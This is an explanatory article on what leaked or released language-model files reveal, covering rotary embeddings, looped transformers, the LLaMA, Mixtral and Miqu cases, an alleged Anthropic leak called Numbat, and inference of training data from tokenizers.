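| 10,000 | 6.3 | 628 | 54,410 | 60 of 64 |
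| 1,000,000 | 6.3 | 6,283 | about 5.06 million | 40 of 64 |

The first LLaMA used a base of 10,000 and a context length of 2,048 tokens. Over that distance, 41 of its 64 pairs complete a turn. In Mixtral, which has a base of 1,000,000 and 16 times the context, 40 do. Developers raise the base when they want a longer context because this keeps the rotations in roughly the same range as in a model with a shorter context. An unusually high base, such as the one Miqu shares with Mixtral, therefore suggests that someone designed or adapted the model for long texts.

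GPT-2's maximum context length is visible in its weights because its position table has one row per position. Rotary embeddings set no such limit, because their formula works for any position. The maximum in a rotary model's configuration file is a number chosen by whoever wrote the file. Anyone could change Mixtral's from 32,768 to a million without making any tensor the wrong shape.

The same maximum can also result from different training histories. Developers can train on long texts from the start, but to save money they more often train on short texts first, then raise the base or rescale the positions and continue for a while on longer texts. DeepSeek-V3 went from 4,096 tokens to about 32,000 and then to about 128,000, with only 1,000 training steps at each of the two longer lengths. Its configuration file gives the original 4,096 and a scaling factor of 40, which multiply to the stated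 maximum of 163,840. The file therefore gives some evidence of the extension, but it omits the middle stage and states a longer context than DeepSeek used in training.

Successive versions of one model can differ in the same way. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with a context length of 1 million tokens. Willison notes that GLM-5.1, which is similar in size, had a context length of 200,000.

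An analyst who can run the model can at least measure the context length it handles well, by feeding it long documents and recording the prediction error at each position. The error normally falls as the model gets more text, then tends to rise once the distances exceed what it has learned to use. This gives a working context length, which may be shorter or longer than the stated one. The test can't distinguish a model trained on long texts throughout from one trained on them only at the end.

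### Layers that run more than once

Counting layers is nearly foolproof for an ordinary transformer but can mislead for a looped one, which sends each token through some of its layers several times using the same weights. Two laboratories announced looped models in November 2026.

Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), 12 of the model's 24 layers run three times per token, so each token passes through 48 layers in total. The model uses 3.1 billion distinct weights per text token, but because it reuses some of them, it does as much computation as a model without loops that uses 5.4 billion. An estimate based on the tensor shapes alone would therefore be about 43% too low.

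Z.ai's GLM-5.4 came three days later. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes a model of 750 billion weights in which layers 1 to 26 run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice and the last 24 run once, for a total of 106 passes through 78 stored layers. Z.ai made it by continuing to train GLM-5 with the loop in place. GLM-5 also has 78 layers and, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1*, 744 billion weights. Someone with both sets of tensors would find the same number of layers in each, and could easily take GLM-5.4 for GLM-5 with more training and no loop.

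The loop may still leave one trace. When Z.ai first ran the middle layers twice, the numbers passing through the network grew too large for the later layers. Z.ai then added a gate that controls how much of the new result to keep for each token on each pass. A learned gate needs weights, so extra tensors in layers 27 to 54 would show an analyst where to look for the loop. If each pass had its own gate weights, their shape might also give the number of passes. *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026) quotes Z.ai's plan to release the weights after "safety hardening", but as of late November nobody outside the company could check how the model stores the gates.

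Other parts of the design would still be invisible because they have no weights. On the second pass, GLM-5.4 reuses the earlier tokens that the first pass selected for attention and adds only a short window of its own, which Maier gives as 128 tokens.

These choices can make two models with almost identical tensor lists perform quite differently. Z.ai compared looped and unlooped versions of a 30-billion-weight model with identical parameter counts. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the unlooped version scored 19.17 and the looped version scored 30.42. The looped version also used about 10% more training computation, so the loop may not explain the whole gain.

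### Finding the missing settings

The configuration file is the first place to look, but it can be wrong. People who convert models often start from the file of a similar model, and software fills absent fields with defaults. A wrong head size usually ruins the output, so someone notices and corrects it, but a wrong maximum context or sliding window can go unnoticed for months because it affects only long texts.

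Inference code, if the leak includes it, is better evidence for rules that have no standard field, such as the order of steps in a router. An engineer can see what the program does with each tensor by reading the code, without running it. If the code supports several models, the analyst also needs the settings that determine which parts of it run.

If both are missing, the analyst has to run the network with each candidate setting and keep the settings with the lowest prediction error. The usual measure is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct next token. A model that gave 32,000 tokens equal probability would score 10.4. A good model scores around 2 on ordinary English, so a serious mistake in the settings is easy to spot.

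For a model like Mixtral, the search covers only 96 combinations, from two head sizes, eight possible numbers of active experts, two activation functions and three plausible bases. Loops make the search much larger. A model with 78 layers has 3,081 unbroken blocks of layers that could be repeated, and each could repeat two, three or more times. An analyst would want some other clue first, such as a set of gates in the middle of the network.

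Statistics on the weights may also help narrow down the head size. Rotary embeddings rotate some pairs of dimensions in each head quickly and others hardly at all, so training may give the rows for fast and slow pairs different typical sizes. If row sizes in a key matrix follow a pattern that repeats every 128 rows, each head probably has 128 dimensions.

Some settings have too little effect to recover in this way. Lowering the small constant in the normalisation steps from 0.00001 to 0.000001 often changes the prediction error by less than it varies between two samples of text. Rounded weights make such settings even harder to recover, because rounding adds its own errors.

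The best-scoring number of loops may also differ from the number the developer used in training. Thinking Machines Lab released a research version of its model that can run with different numbers of loops. The lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that this version's scores on a test of serial reasoning kept rising up to ten loops, twice as many as in training. An analyst who chose the best-scoring number would get the training setting wrong. The test doesn't measure prediction error, and a model trained with a fixed number of loops might have a sharper optimum. But the result is a good reason to treat a recovered loop count as a setting that works, not necessarily the one used in training.

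The research version also worked with too few loops. Thinking Machines Lab measured how long a task it could do without writing out its reasoning. With one pass, it could do tasks that would take a person 16 seconds, and with three passes, 37 seconds. Someone who ran such a model without knowing about the loop might conclude that it was rather weak.

### The Mixtral torrent

Mistral released Mixtral on 8 December 2023 by posting a link to an 87-gigabyte torrent (Willison, *Mixtral of experts*), with almost no explanation. It published a write-up three days later. Until then, outsiders had to get the model running from the files, as they would after a leak.

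The torrent's name, Mixtral-8x7b-32kseqlen, indicated a mixture of eight experts and a context of about 32,000 tokens. A short settings file gave the main sizes, including the head size and the number of active experts (two), so nobody had to guess those. Outsiders had no published program for this architecture, but the router, the experts and the gated feed-forward matrices were familiar enough from earlier research for engineers to write one.

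The group DiscoResearch uploaded a converted copy the same day. The configuration file's history in DiscoResearch's *mixtral-7b-8expert* (2023) shows one edit later on 8 December and another on 9 December, both before Mistral's write-up. The first upload evidently needed corrections, but a usable reconstruction took days at most.

The tensor shapes show that Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion weights. That is fewer than the 56 billion its name suggests, because the eight experts share one set of attention layers and embeddings. At 16 bits each, the weights take 93.4 billion bytes, or 87 gigabytes in the binary units that many programs use, which matches the size of the torrent.

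Weights can be complete and correct while the standard software still can't use them. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B* says that the company's version on Hugging Face has a different file format and parameter names from the torrent, and an early copy of the card adds that Hugging Face's library could not load the model yet.

Outsiders could learn almost nothing from the torrent about how Mistral had trained the model. The Decoder's *Mixtral*, written before there were any benchmarks or blog posts, reports that Mistral "is thought to have used" MegaBlocks, a library for training mixtures of experts. That was a reasonable guess for a start-up with limited computing power, but the tensors could not confirm it, because a different library can train the same architecture and save tensors with the same shapes.

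### The reconstruction of Gemma 3n

Google's Gemma 3n, a small model for phones, presented nearly the opposite problem. Google released a preview in a compiled format in May 2025, about a month before the ordinary checkpoint. Compiling turns a network into a list of low-level operations for a particular kind of device. The compiled file includes the rules that an ordinary checkpoint leaves out, but it can obscure the larger structure. An attention layer that might be clearly named in an ordinary checkpoint becomes a long run of multiplications, reshapes and additions.

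GitHub user antimatter15 reverse-engineered the preview. SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n*, a summary of the project, explains that the download was a zip archive of compiled parts. The user extracted the operations with a parsing library, then used the language models Claude and Gemini to help interpret them and draft equivalent code in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. The work relied on reading the file rather than matching the model's predictions.

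It recovered several real features. The embedding and output matrices contained identical weights. Each layer had its own additional embeddings, which a phone can load from storage as needed instead of keeping in memory. The user also recognised LAuReL, which adds a small learned path alongside a layer's residual connection, using two narrow matrices in place of one large square one. SourcePulse puts the saving at about 16 times, which is what replacing a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix with two 2,048 by 64 matrices would give.

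Google's *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* had already mentioned the per-layer embeddings, the sharing of cached keys and values between layers, and MatFormer, a way of training a smaller model inside a larger one. The project showed how outsiders could find a feature such as the per-layer embeddings in the file once they knew roughly what to look for, but finding LAuReL is the more impressive result.

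The user thought the image component was probably based on MobileNetV4, an existing Google design. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n*, published with the full release, identifies it as MobileNet-V5, a successor. An analyst can only match a component to designs that are already public, and a new version of a design often looks like the old one.

The same account describes AltUp, which SourcePulse does not list among the project's findings. AltUp keeps several versions of each token's vector, runs the full layer on one of them, and updates the rest with an estimate that takes less compute. The matrices for those estimates are in the files, but the choice of which version gets the full layer is a setting, not a tensor. MatFormer is even harder to detect, because the smaller model uses part of the larger one's weights and no tensor's shape shows where that part ends.

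The reconstruction was also never complete enough to test. SourcePulse describes the code as an exploratory draft that needs more work before it will run. Another attempt, *gemma-3n-E2B-prototype-pytorch* by the user h4shy, leaves out vision and fills gaps with "some generic values", and h4shy warns that it is unlikely to work. Hugging Face counts 975 million weights in that copy, while Google's smaller Gemma 3n has about 5 billion, so much of the model is evidently missing. Neither project could include audio, because the preview files did not contain it, according to Google's *gemma 3n E4B it litert preview*.

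## What did the LLaMA and Miqu leaks disclose?

Meta announced LLaMA in late February 2023. It published a paper and code for running the model, but sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of all four model sizes on 4chan. The paper had already described LLaMA's design, so the leak mattered mainly because it let people run the model. An anonymous user uploaded Miqu in January 2024 without a paper, and at first outsiders did not know which company had trained it.

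### What Meta had already published

Touvron and colleagues listed the layers, width and attention heads of each size of LLaMA. They also gave training settings that are not stored in the weights. The two smaller models used a peak learning rate of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ and trained on 1 trillion tokens. The two larger ones used half that rate and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each update used about 4 million tokens, so the larger models took roughly 350,000 updates. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 updates, then fell gradually to a tenth of its peak.

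The paper describes the training data in just as much detail. Meta took 67% of the text from filtered copies of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and 15% from C4, another filtered version of the same archive. The rest came from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange. Meta trained the largest model on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about 21 days.

Set beside the paper, the leaked files added rather little about the design.

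| Fact | Main text of Meta's paper | Leaked files |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and width | Yes | Yes |
| Feed-forward width | As an approximate rule | Exactly |
| Vocabulary size | No | Yes, 32,000 |
| Method for building the tokenizer | Yes | Partly |
| The tokens themselves | No | Yes |
| Context length | No | No |
| Data sources and their shares | Yes | No |
| Learning rate, batch size, number of tokens | Yes | No |
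| Trained weights | No | Yes |

### What the torrent added

*llama-dl*, a download page from 4 March by the GitHub user shawwn, listed every file with its size in bytes. The four models totalled 235 gigabytes. Each had a 101-byte parameter file, a list of checksums and one to eight weight files. All four shared a tokenizer file of about 500 kilobytes.

The parameter file mostly repeated the paper. It added the value 256, used to round the feed-forward width, and the small constant in the normalisation steps. Neither was much of a secret, since Meta's code for the next version, Llama 2, has default values for both, according to Mintlify's documentation. The parameter file didn't include a context length, but Facebook Research's documentation for fairseq2, Meta's library for training models, gives a default of 2,048 tokens.

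The tokenizer file was a more substantial addition because it contained the actual list of tokens. Meta had described the tokenizer's method, including splitting every number into single digits. Approved researchers already had the list, so the leak only widened access to it.

The larger models came in several files, called shards, because Meta had split most of their matrices so that several chips could share the work. The smallest model had one shard, and the others had two, four and eight. The README that Touvron and colleagues published with their code lists the same numbers of shards, though it's unclear whether it listed them before the leak.

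Shard counts are a poor guide to the hardware a model needs. LLaMA-13B came in two shards, yet the LLaMA paper reports that it runs on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. The counts might instead reflect how Meta divided the models during training, since the paper mentions splitting the network across chips, but Meta could just as easily have split the files for users' convenience.

The file sizes confirm that the weights are stored in a two-byte number format. The smallest model has 6,738,415,616 weights, which take up 13,476,831,232 bytes in that format. Its file is only 108,284 bytes longer, enough for tensor names and packaging but too few for any undisclosed part of the network.

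For the largest model, the same sum is about 20.4 megabytes less than the total size of its eight files. Duplicated normalisation vectors would explain most of the gap. These vectors are too small to be worth splitting, so each shard would normally have its own copy, and seven extra copies of 161 vectors take up 18.5 megabytes. The exact count of weights is 65.29 billion, slightly more than the 65.2 billion given in the paper. Beyond small corrections like this, the tensors could add little to Meta's description of the architecture.

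### How outsiders knew the LLaMA files were genuine

The LLaMA torrent included a working link to Meta's own server, which the torrent's creator probably didn't mean to share. In an interview, independent researcher Shawn Presser (shawwn, 2023) described finding the link while looking through the partly downloaded files. Meta had apparently generated it for the person who leaked the model. The link was much faster than the torrent, so Presser announced it publicly, and Meta disabled it within two hours.

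Outsiders also had an unusually good way to confirm that the leaked weights came from Meta without a statement from the company. After downloading the models through Meta's link, shawwn opened the folder in a torrent program, which immediately began sharing the files with others. Torrent programs check every piece of a file against a fingerprint stored in the torrent, so the files from Meta's server must have been identical to the leaked ones.

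The checksums in the torrent were much weaker evidence. They let a downloader detect damaged files, but anyone who had altered the weights could have written new checksums to match.

The link also put the leaker at risk. shawwn thought Meta could identify the leaker by checking its records for who had received that address. So the most novel information in the torrent may have been about the leak rather than the model.

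Many early users thought LLaMA was poor even though its weights were genuine, and shawwn blamed the settings in Meta's example code. The code set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to 0.8 and did not penalize repetition. After changing these settings, shawwn found the output far better, though this was one person's impression and not a controlled test. Such settings are separate from the weights and can easily distort a comparison between an unknown model and a known one.

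### Tracing Miqu to Llama 2 and Mistral

Around 28 January 2024, according to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on 4chan the same day. The files were quantised, which made them small enough for enthusiasts to run at home. Users soon suspected that the model came from Mistral. Some thought Mistral itself had leaked it, since the company had released Mixtral through an unexplained torrent seven weeks earlier.

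Their case combined evidence from the files with evidence from the model's behaviour.

| Clue | Kind of evidence | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| 80 layers, a width of 8,192, 8 key-value heads | File: shapes and metadata | The design of Llama 2 70B |
| Llama 2's list of 32,000 tokens | File: tokenizer | A model built from Llama 2 |
| Rotary base of 1,000,000, context of about 32,000 tokens | File: metadata | Adaptation for long texts, with settings like Mixtral's |
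| Good answers in Mistral's prompt format | Behaviour | Post-training by Mistral |
| Answers similar to those of Mistral's paid models | Behaviour | The same developer |
| The name "miqu" | The uploader's choice | "Mistral quantised" |

The shapes of Miqu's weights were certain, but they did not prove that it was derived from Llama 2. Meta had published that design in 2023, and any company with enough chips could have trained a network of the same shape from scratch. The tokenizer gave a little more evidence. Llama 2 and Mistral's first model both had 32,000 tokens, but the tokens differed, so the contents of the list were more informative than its length. A developer who starts from existing weights usually keeps the tokenizer, because the embedding rows are tied to it. On its own, though, the tokenizer suggested that the model came from Meta rather than Mistral.

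Miqu's long context ruled out the possibility that it was an unmodified Llama 2. Mintlify lists a context length of 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 70B, an eighth of Miqu's. The stated maximum proves little by itself, but the rotary base is harder to fake. If Miqu worked well with a base of 1,000,000, someone had trained it with that base. It was not necessarily Mistral, since Meta's Code Llama, a family of programming models built from Llama 2, had used the same base in 2023.

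The Miqu files gave good evidence that someone had adapted a Llama 2 design for long texts, but only a hint of who had done it. The case that it was Mistral relied much more on how the model behaved.

Miqu's uploader claimed on its Hugging Face page that the model used Mistral's prompt format, the layout that marks where a user's message starts and ends. Users could test this claim because a model usually responds best in the format it learned. They also compared Miqu's answers with those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral then offered only as a paid service. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Miqu matched or beat Mixtral in most cases in early tests, and beat Mistral Medium in some.

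A hobbyist could plausibly have made a model like Miqu by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on answers collected from Mistral's paid service. Such a model would use Mistral's prompt format, sound like Mistral's models, and have exactly the same tensor shapes as Miqu. Miqu's high scores made this origin less likely but didn't rule it out. Comparing Miqu's weights directly with Llama 2's published weights could have tested whether Miqu was derived from Llama 2, but it couldn't have shown who did the later training.

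The name "Miqu" was the weakest clue that the model came from Mistral. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase quoted by VentureBeat, wondered whether it stood for "MIstral QUantized". The guess fitted, but anyone trying to pass off another model as Mistral's would also have picked a name like that.

### What Arthur Mensch's statement settled

On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed in a post that VentureBeat reproduces that the model was Mistral's. He attributed the leak to an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. The model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster. The leaked version was quantised and watermarked. Pretraining had finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023.

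This settled three points that the files had left open: Mistral had done the later training, a customer's employee had leaked the model, and the weights were at least four months old. It also explained the odd mixture of clues. Mistral had started from Llama 2 to save time, because it wanted to offer its first customers something quickly. Analyzing the tensors could not have revealed the date or the motive.

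The watermark is harder to assess, because Mensch didn't explain how it worked. A company that gives each customer a slightly different copy of a model can later identify the source of a leak. It might hide the difference in the weights or in the way the model answers certain prompts. If Mistral marked the weights before quantising them, the changes must have been large enough to survive the rounding. Outsiders with only one copy had nothing to compare it with, so they would have had trouble finding such a mark even knowing it was there.

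Mensch did not disclose the training data, the number of tokens, the learning rate or the methods that turned the model into an assistant, and the files do not contain them either. Miqu's strong results suggested that Mistral's extra training had improved on Llama 2, but did not show which part of the training was responsible. A rival who wanted to repeat the improvement on a new model would have known the starting model and the final weights, but very little about the training between them.

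Mistral didn't force the files offline. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the same page, one user asked for the model to be removed out of respect for Mistral, and others promised to upload it again if it was.

### What quantisation removed

The uploader shared Miqu at roughly two, four and five bits per weight, and the 16-bit original has never appeared. The versions with fewer bits lose more information. The five-bit format mostly divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores each weight as one of 32 evenly spaced levels. If the weights in a block follow a bell curve, they span about four standard deviations, so neighbouring levels are about 0.13 standard deviations apart and the typical rounding error is about 0.04. The two-bit version has only four levels per block, and its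 typical error is closer to a third of a standard deviation.

Quantisation preserves the weights' broad properties well. By the same estimate, the five-bit weights have a correlation of about 0.999 with the originals, and the two-bit weights about 0.95, so an analyst could still compare whole matrices with Llama 2's. The normalisation vectors are even closer to the originals, because the conversion software leaves them unquantised.

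Rounding to five bits erases fine detail. If late fine-tuning had moved a weight by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the weight would still round to the same level as before more than nine times out of ten. The rounding also hides which 16-bit format Mistral used. Even if Mistral had left a Llama 2 matrix untouched, the two copies would match exactly only if the analyst first quantised Llama 2 in the same way.

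A user called 152334H soon posted what Labonne called a "good unquantized version". The name is misleading because the converted 16-bit numbers kept the rounding from quantization, as FP8 weights do when converted to BF16. The conversion did make the model easier to fine-tune with standard software.

### Numbat, an alleged leak

In November 2026 an anonymous account, burner22, uploaded files that it presented as an unfinished Anthropic model. In *numbat*, the account described a mixture of experts with about 14 trillion weights and included a configuration file, code for running the network, a tokenizer and an excerpt from a training log. There is no good evidence that Anthropic made any of it, so the stated architecture should not count as information about any real model.

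The page's main evidence is the codename numbat. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* lists numbat among the codenames in it, with a comment about removing a section when that model launches. Fortune (2026) reports that the leak exposed around 500,000 lines of code but no model weights, and that Anthropic attributed it to human error in packaging a release. The codename is real, but anyone could have borrowed it, because it had been public for about eight months when the upload appeared.

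A second argument, that all the parts fit together, provides no evidence of where the files came from, because the parts of a forgery would fit together too. The code has a place for every tensor, the sizes match the index, and the compressed numbers decode correctly. But whoever writes a configuration file can also write a short program that creates tensors of the right shapes, fills them with random numbers, and compresses them with standard software. The code will then load every tensor without an error, so these checks catch only careless mistakes.

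Plausible details don't show that a leak is real either. burner22 wrote that just holding the weights would take about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Anyone could have estimated this from Amazon's published specifications. Each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 7.72 terabytes of weights would fill about 80 chips.

Some objections to the upload are also weaker than they look. One is that Hugging Face counts 6.8 trillion parameters, less than half the figure on the page. In the claimed format, NVFP4, each weight takes four bits and every 16 weights share an eight-bit multiplier, so a weight takes 4.5 bits on average and 7.72 terabytes would hold about 13.7 trillion weights. Counting packed bytes, which hold two weights each, as single weights is a common error with 4-bit formats and would give about 6.9 trillion. Packing can therefore account for nearly all of the conflict. This doesn't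 support burner22's story, though, since random numbers in the same format would give the same two totals.

A more serious challenge is the claim that parts of the upload match untrained random numbers. Anyone with the files could check this, because training leaves structure in a matrix that independent random numbers lack. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02 should have a largest singular value of about 2.56, while trained matrices usually have at least a few singular values well above that. Four-bit rounding would blur this difference but not remove it.

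burner22 placed this checkpoint at step 1,830,000 of about 1,960,000, or 93% of the way through pretraining. By then, the embeddings and main attention matrices of a real checkpoint should be far from random, though a few experts that the router had seldom used might be barely trained. If the embeddings and attention matrices matched untrained weights, the account on the page would be false.

Testing the embedding matrix would take less computation, because nobody would have to run a 14-trillion-weight network. In a trained model, tokens with related meanings, such as the days of the week, usually have similar rows, whereas in a random matrix their rows would be no more alike than any others. Passing this test would only show that somebody had trained the embeddings. A forger could copy them from an open model, so an analyst would also have to compare them with published ones.

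As of early December 2026, neither a statement from Anthropic nor a complete independent test of the tensors appears to have publicly settled whether Numbat is genuine. The LLaMA files matched copies from Meta's server, and Mistral's chief executive acknowledged Miqu within days. No comparable evidence links Numbat to Anthropic, its supposed maker. Anthropic's silence does not confirm the leak, since a company has reasons to say nothing about a genuine leak and little need to answer every fake.

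## What does the tokenizer say about the training data?

Miqu's list of 32,000 tokens helped outsiders connect the model with Llama 2. A tokenizer can also reveal something about the text a developer collected. Developers add a few special tokens by hand, but a program chooses the rest based on which strings are common in a large sample of documents.

### Byte-pair encoding

Nearly all modern language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. To build the vocabulary, a program splits a sample of text into words and each word into single bytes or characters. It then counts how often each adjacent pair occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token everywhere it appears, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. The tokenizer file usually lists these joins, called merges, in order, because the tokenizer has to apply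 them to new text in the same order.

A sample of 17 words contains "the" five times, "hen" four times, "then" twice, and the French words "que" five times and "qui" once. The pair "he" appears in 11 of the words, so it becomes the first new token. The first five merges are as follows.

| Step | Merge | Count | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 11 | t + h, 7 |
| 2 | t + he | 7 | he + n and q + u, 6 each |
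| 3 | q + u | 6 | u + e, 5 |
| 4 | qu + e | 5 | he + n, 4 |
| 5 | he + n | 4 | the + n, 2 |

The program has to recount the pairs after every merge. "he + n" occurs six times after the first merge, but the second merge turns "then" into "the" plus "n", which leaves four. The finished file doesn't include these counts, but the order of the merges shows that each chosen pair was at least as common as every other pair at that step.

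### From merge order to proportions

Suppose an analyst has this merge list but not the 17 words, and wants to estimate f, the share of the words that were French. The analyst can use other samples of English and French to measure how often each pair occurs per word in each language. At step 2, "t + he" occurs in 7 of every 11 English words, and "q + u" in every French word. The tokenizer merged "t + he" first, so (1 − f) × 7/11 must be at least f, which means f is at most 39%. At step 4, the tokenizer merged "qu + e", which occurs in 5 of every 6 French words, before "he + n", which occurs in 4 of every 11 English words, so f is at least 30%. The true share is 6 out of 17, or 35%.

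Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, extended this reasoning to more than a hundred languages and kinds of text. For each merge m and each rival pair p, they write

α₁c₁(m) + … + αₙcₙ(m) ≥ α₁c₁(p) + … + αₙcₙ(p)

Here αᵢ is the unknown share of category i, and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in a sample of that category after all the earlier merges. The samples are never exactly the text that the developer used, so some of these inequalities contradict each other. The method allows violations and finds the shares that minimize the total violation. This is a linear program, which standard software solves well.

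Tens of thousands of merges, each with many rivals, can give tens of billions of inequalities. Hayase and colleagues start by guessing equal shares, find the inequalities that this guess violates, solve the problem with only those, and repeat until they find no new violations. This can take up to a day for a commercial tokenizer.

To test the method, they trained 100 tokenizers for each kind of mixture, each on 10 gigabytes of text in known, randomly chosen proportions. The table shows their results for mixtures of five categories, converted into typical errors in percentage points.

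| Mixture | Linear program | Best simpler method | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural languages | 0.02 | 9 | 20 |
| Programming languages | 0.06 | 5 | 20 |
| Kinds of text, mostly English | 1.3 | 14 | 20 |

The simpler methods measure how compactly the tokenizer encodes each category, or find the category in which each token is most common. Both ignore the merge order. Books, web pages and encyclopedia articles are the hardest categories to separate because they share most of their vocabulary.

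These errors are a best case, because the comparison text came from the same sources as the tokenizers' training text. When Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on web pages but counted pairs in Wikipedia, the typical error for ten languages rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7. The error was also larger, about 0.9 points, for tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes, as LLaMA's does. Someone analysing a leaked model would have to guess what comparison text to use, so the larger errors are more realistic.

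### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to tokenizers that companies had published. Most of the models are out of date, but the estimates show how developers' priorities changed between 2019 and 2024.

| Tokenizer | Estimated training sample |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code, 3% non-English text |
| GPT-4o | 39% non-English text |
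| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 39% English |
| Mistral Nemo | 47% non-English text |

The GPT-2 result matches OpenAI's disclosure that it had filtered that model's data to keep only English. The results for books are harder to believe. The method attributed between 7% and 26% of every tokenizer's training data to books, including 15% for GPT-2, whose dataset OpenAI had built from web links. That dataset probably contained some books, but the method may also mistake well-edited web pages for books.

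An analyst should first check whether any of a tokenizer's merges were copied from another tokenizer. Llama 3's first 100,000 merges are copied from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so they reflect OpenAI's text, not Meta's. Hayase and colleagues analysed only the 27,744 merges that Meta added, and estimated that the sample used to learn them was 48% non-English text.

### Tokenizer data and model data

The method estimates the data mixture used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the one used to train the model. LLaMA is a good test because Meta published the model's data sources. The estimate for its tokenizer is 23% books and 11% web pages, while Meta's paper gives about 4.5% books and 82% web pages for the model. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture with far more books. The gap is much larger than the errors in their tests, but their comparison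 text was not Meta's, so part of the gap could come from error in the method. The estimate matches Meta's list of languages much better, with code and the 20 languages that Meta names accounting for 96% of the estimated mixture.

When developers reuse a tokenizer, analysts can learn less from it about the new model's training data. Meta kept LLaMA's tokenizer for Llama 2, and Mistral kept it when retraining Llama 2 to make Miqu. An analyst who ran the method on Miqu's tokenizer would learn about text Meta had chosen by early 2023, but nothing about the text Mistral added.

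A leak also adds less here if the company has already published its tokenizer, as many do so that customers can count the tokens they pay for. Anthropic had stopped doing this by 2024, with Claude 3, so a leaked tokenizer would be new evidence about a model like that.

### Single websites and phrases

Later work has used tokenizers to look for much smaller parts of the data. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to determine whether a particular website was in the sample used to train a tokenizer. Their best method trains many "shadow" tokenizers, some with the website and some without it, and checks whether the target tokenizer's unusual tokens look more like those of the shadow tokenizers that included the site. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the method ranked a website from the sample as more likely to be included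 than one from outside it 77% of the time.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, raised this to 87.5% with only 20 shadow tokenizers instead of 96. They measure how much of the website's text the target tokenizer encodes with tokens that few of the shadow vocabularies contain. Such a rare token may exist only because that site repeats the string, whereas a common word becomes a token whether or not the site is in the sample. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the sites outside the sample, the method finds 37% of those inside. That is useful for an investigation but far from proof that any one site was in the sample. The method also assumes that the analyst can collect similar text and knows how the developer trained the tokenizer.

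Jain and colleagues found that merge order adds almost nothing to this test, although Hayase and colleagues' method depends entirely on it. The two results are compatible because a whole language changes the order of thousands of merges, whereas one website is usually too small to do more than add a few strings to the vocabulary.

Even a single file can put an odd token in a tokenizer's vocabulary, so an odd token in a leaked vocabulary may have a trivial explanation. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for programming, published their tokenizer's training data, which let Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace some odd tokens to their source. Several tokens, each a long string of Latin words joined together, came from one document about the maximum length of Java variable names. Another token, the name of a Swiss German dialect, came from a source code file with solutions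 to a word game.

A token's number in the vocabulary also gives a rough idea of how common it was in the training data, because the program that builds the vocabulary creates frequent tokens earlier. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained tokenizers on open datasets and measured how frequency falls as the number rises. They used this to estimate token frequencies in GPT-4o's training data.

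In one study, researchers classed 47% (773) of the tokens with more than two Chinese characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary as polluted, mostly by gambling and pornography. They used the ID numbers of one performer's name and related tokens to estimate that about 0.5% of the Chinese web pages in the training data concerned that performer. OpenAI has not published the data, so nobody outside the company can check the figure.

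Spam text also appears on ordinary web pages, so spam tokens don't show that a developer deliberately collected spam sites. Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page in an open dataset with the name of one gambling game repeated 67 times at the top and bottom. They also found no polluted tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary and suggest that its training data may have been cleaner. But GPT-4 used GPT-3.5's tokenizer, which was trained on a sample that was only about 3% non-English, so few long Chinese phrases of any kind would have become tokens.

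### Settings and paths in tokenizer files

LLaMA and Mistral's early models have tokenizers built with the SentencePiece library, whose file format can store training settings as well as tokens. Rust Digger's *sentencepiece_model.proto*, which defines the format, includes a field for the names of the input files. *Package sentencepiece*, documentation for a Java version, also lists fields for the name of the output file, the maximum number of sentences to load and the longest sentence to accept. Developers do leave such settings in published files. For example, code in Docs.rs' *sentencepiece-model 0.1.4* reads one from the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model.

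An analyst can check these fields in seconds with an original LLaMA or Mistral tokenizer file. A path to the input files might include the name of a dataset, a team or a storage system, but names are easy to misread. A folder with "2T" in its name could hold two trillion tokens of the model's training data, a larger pool that the developer later filtered, or files for another project. The limit on the number of sentences is more reliable because the program used it, but it applies only to the sample used to train the tokenizer. Copies converted to other formats may lack all of these fields.

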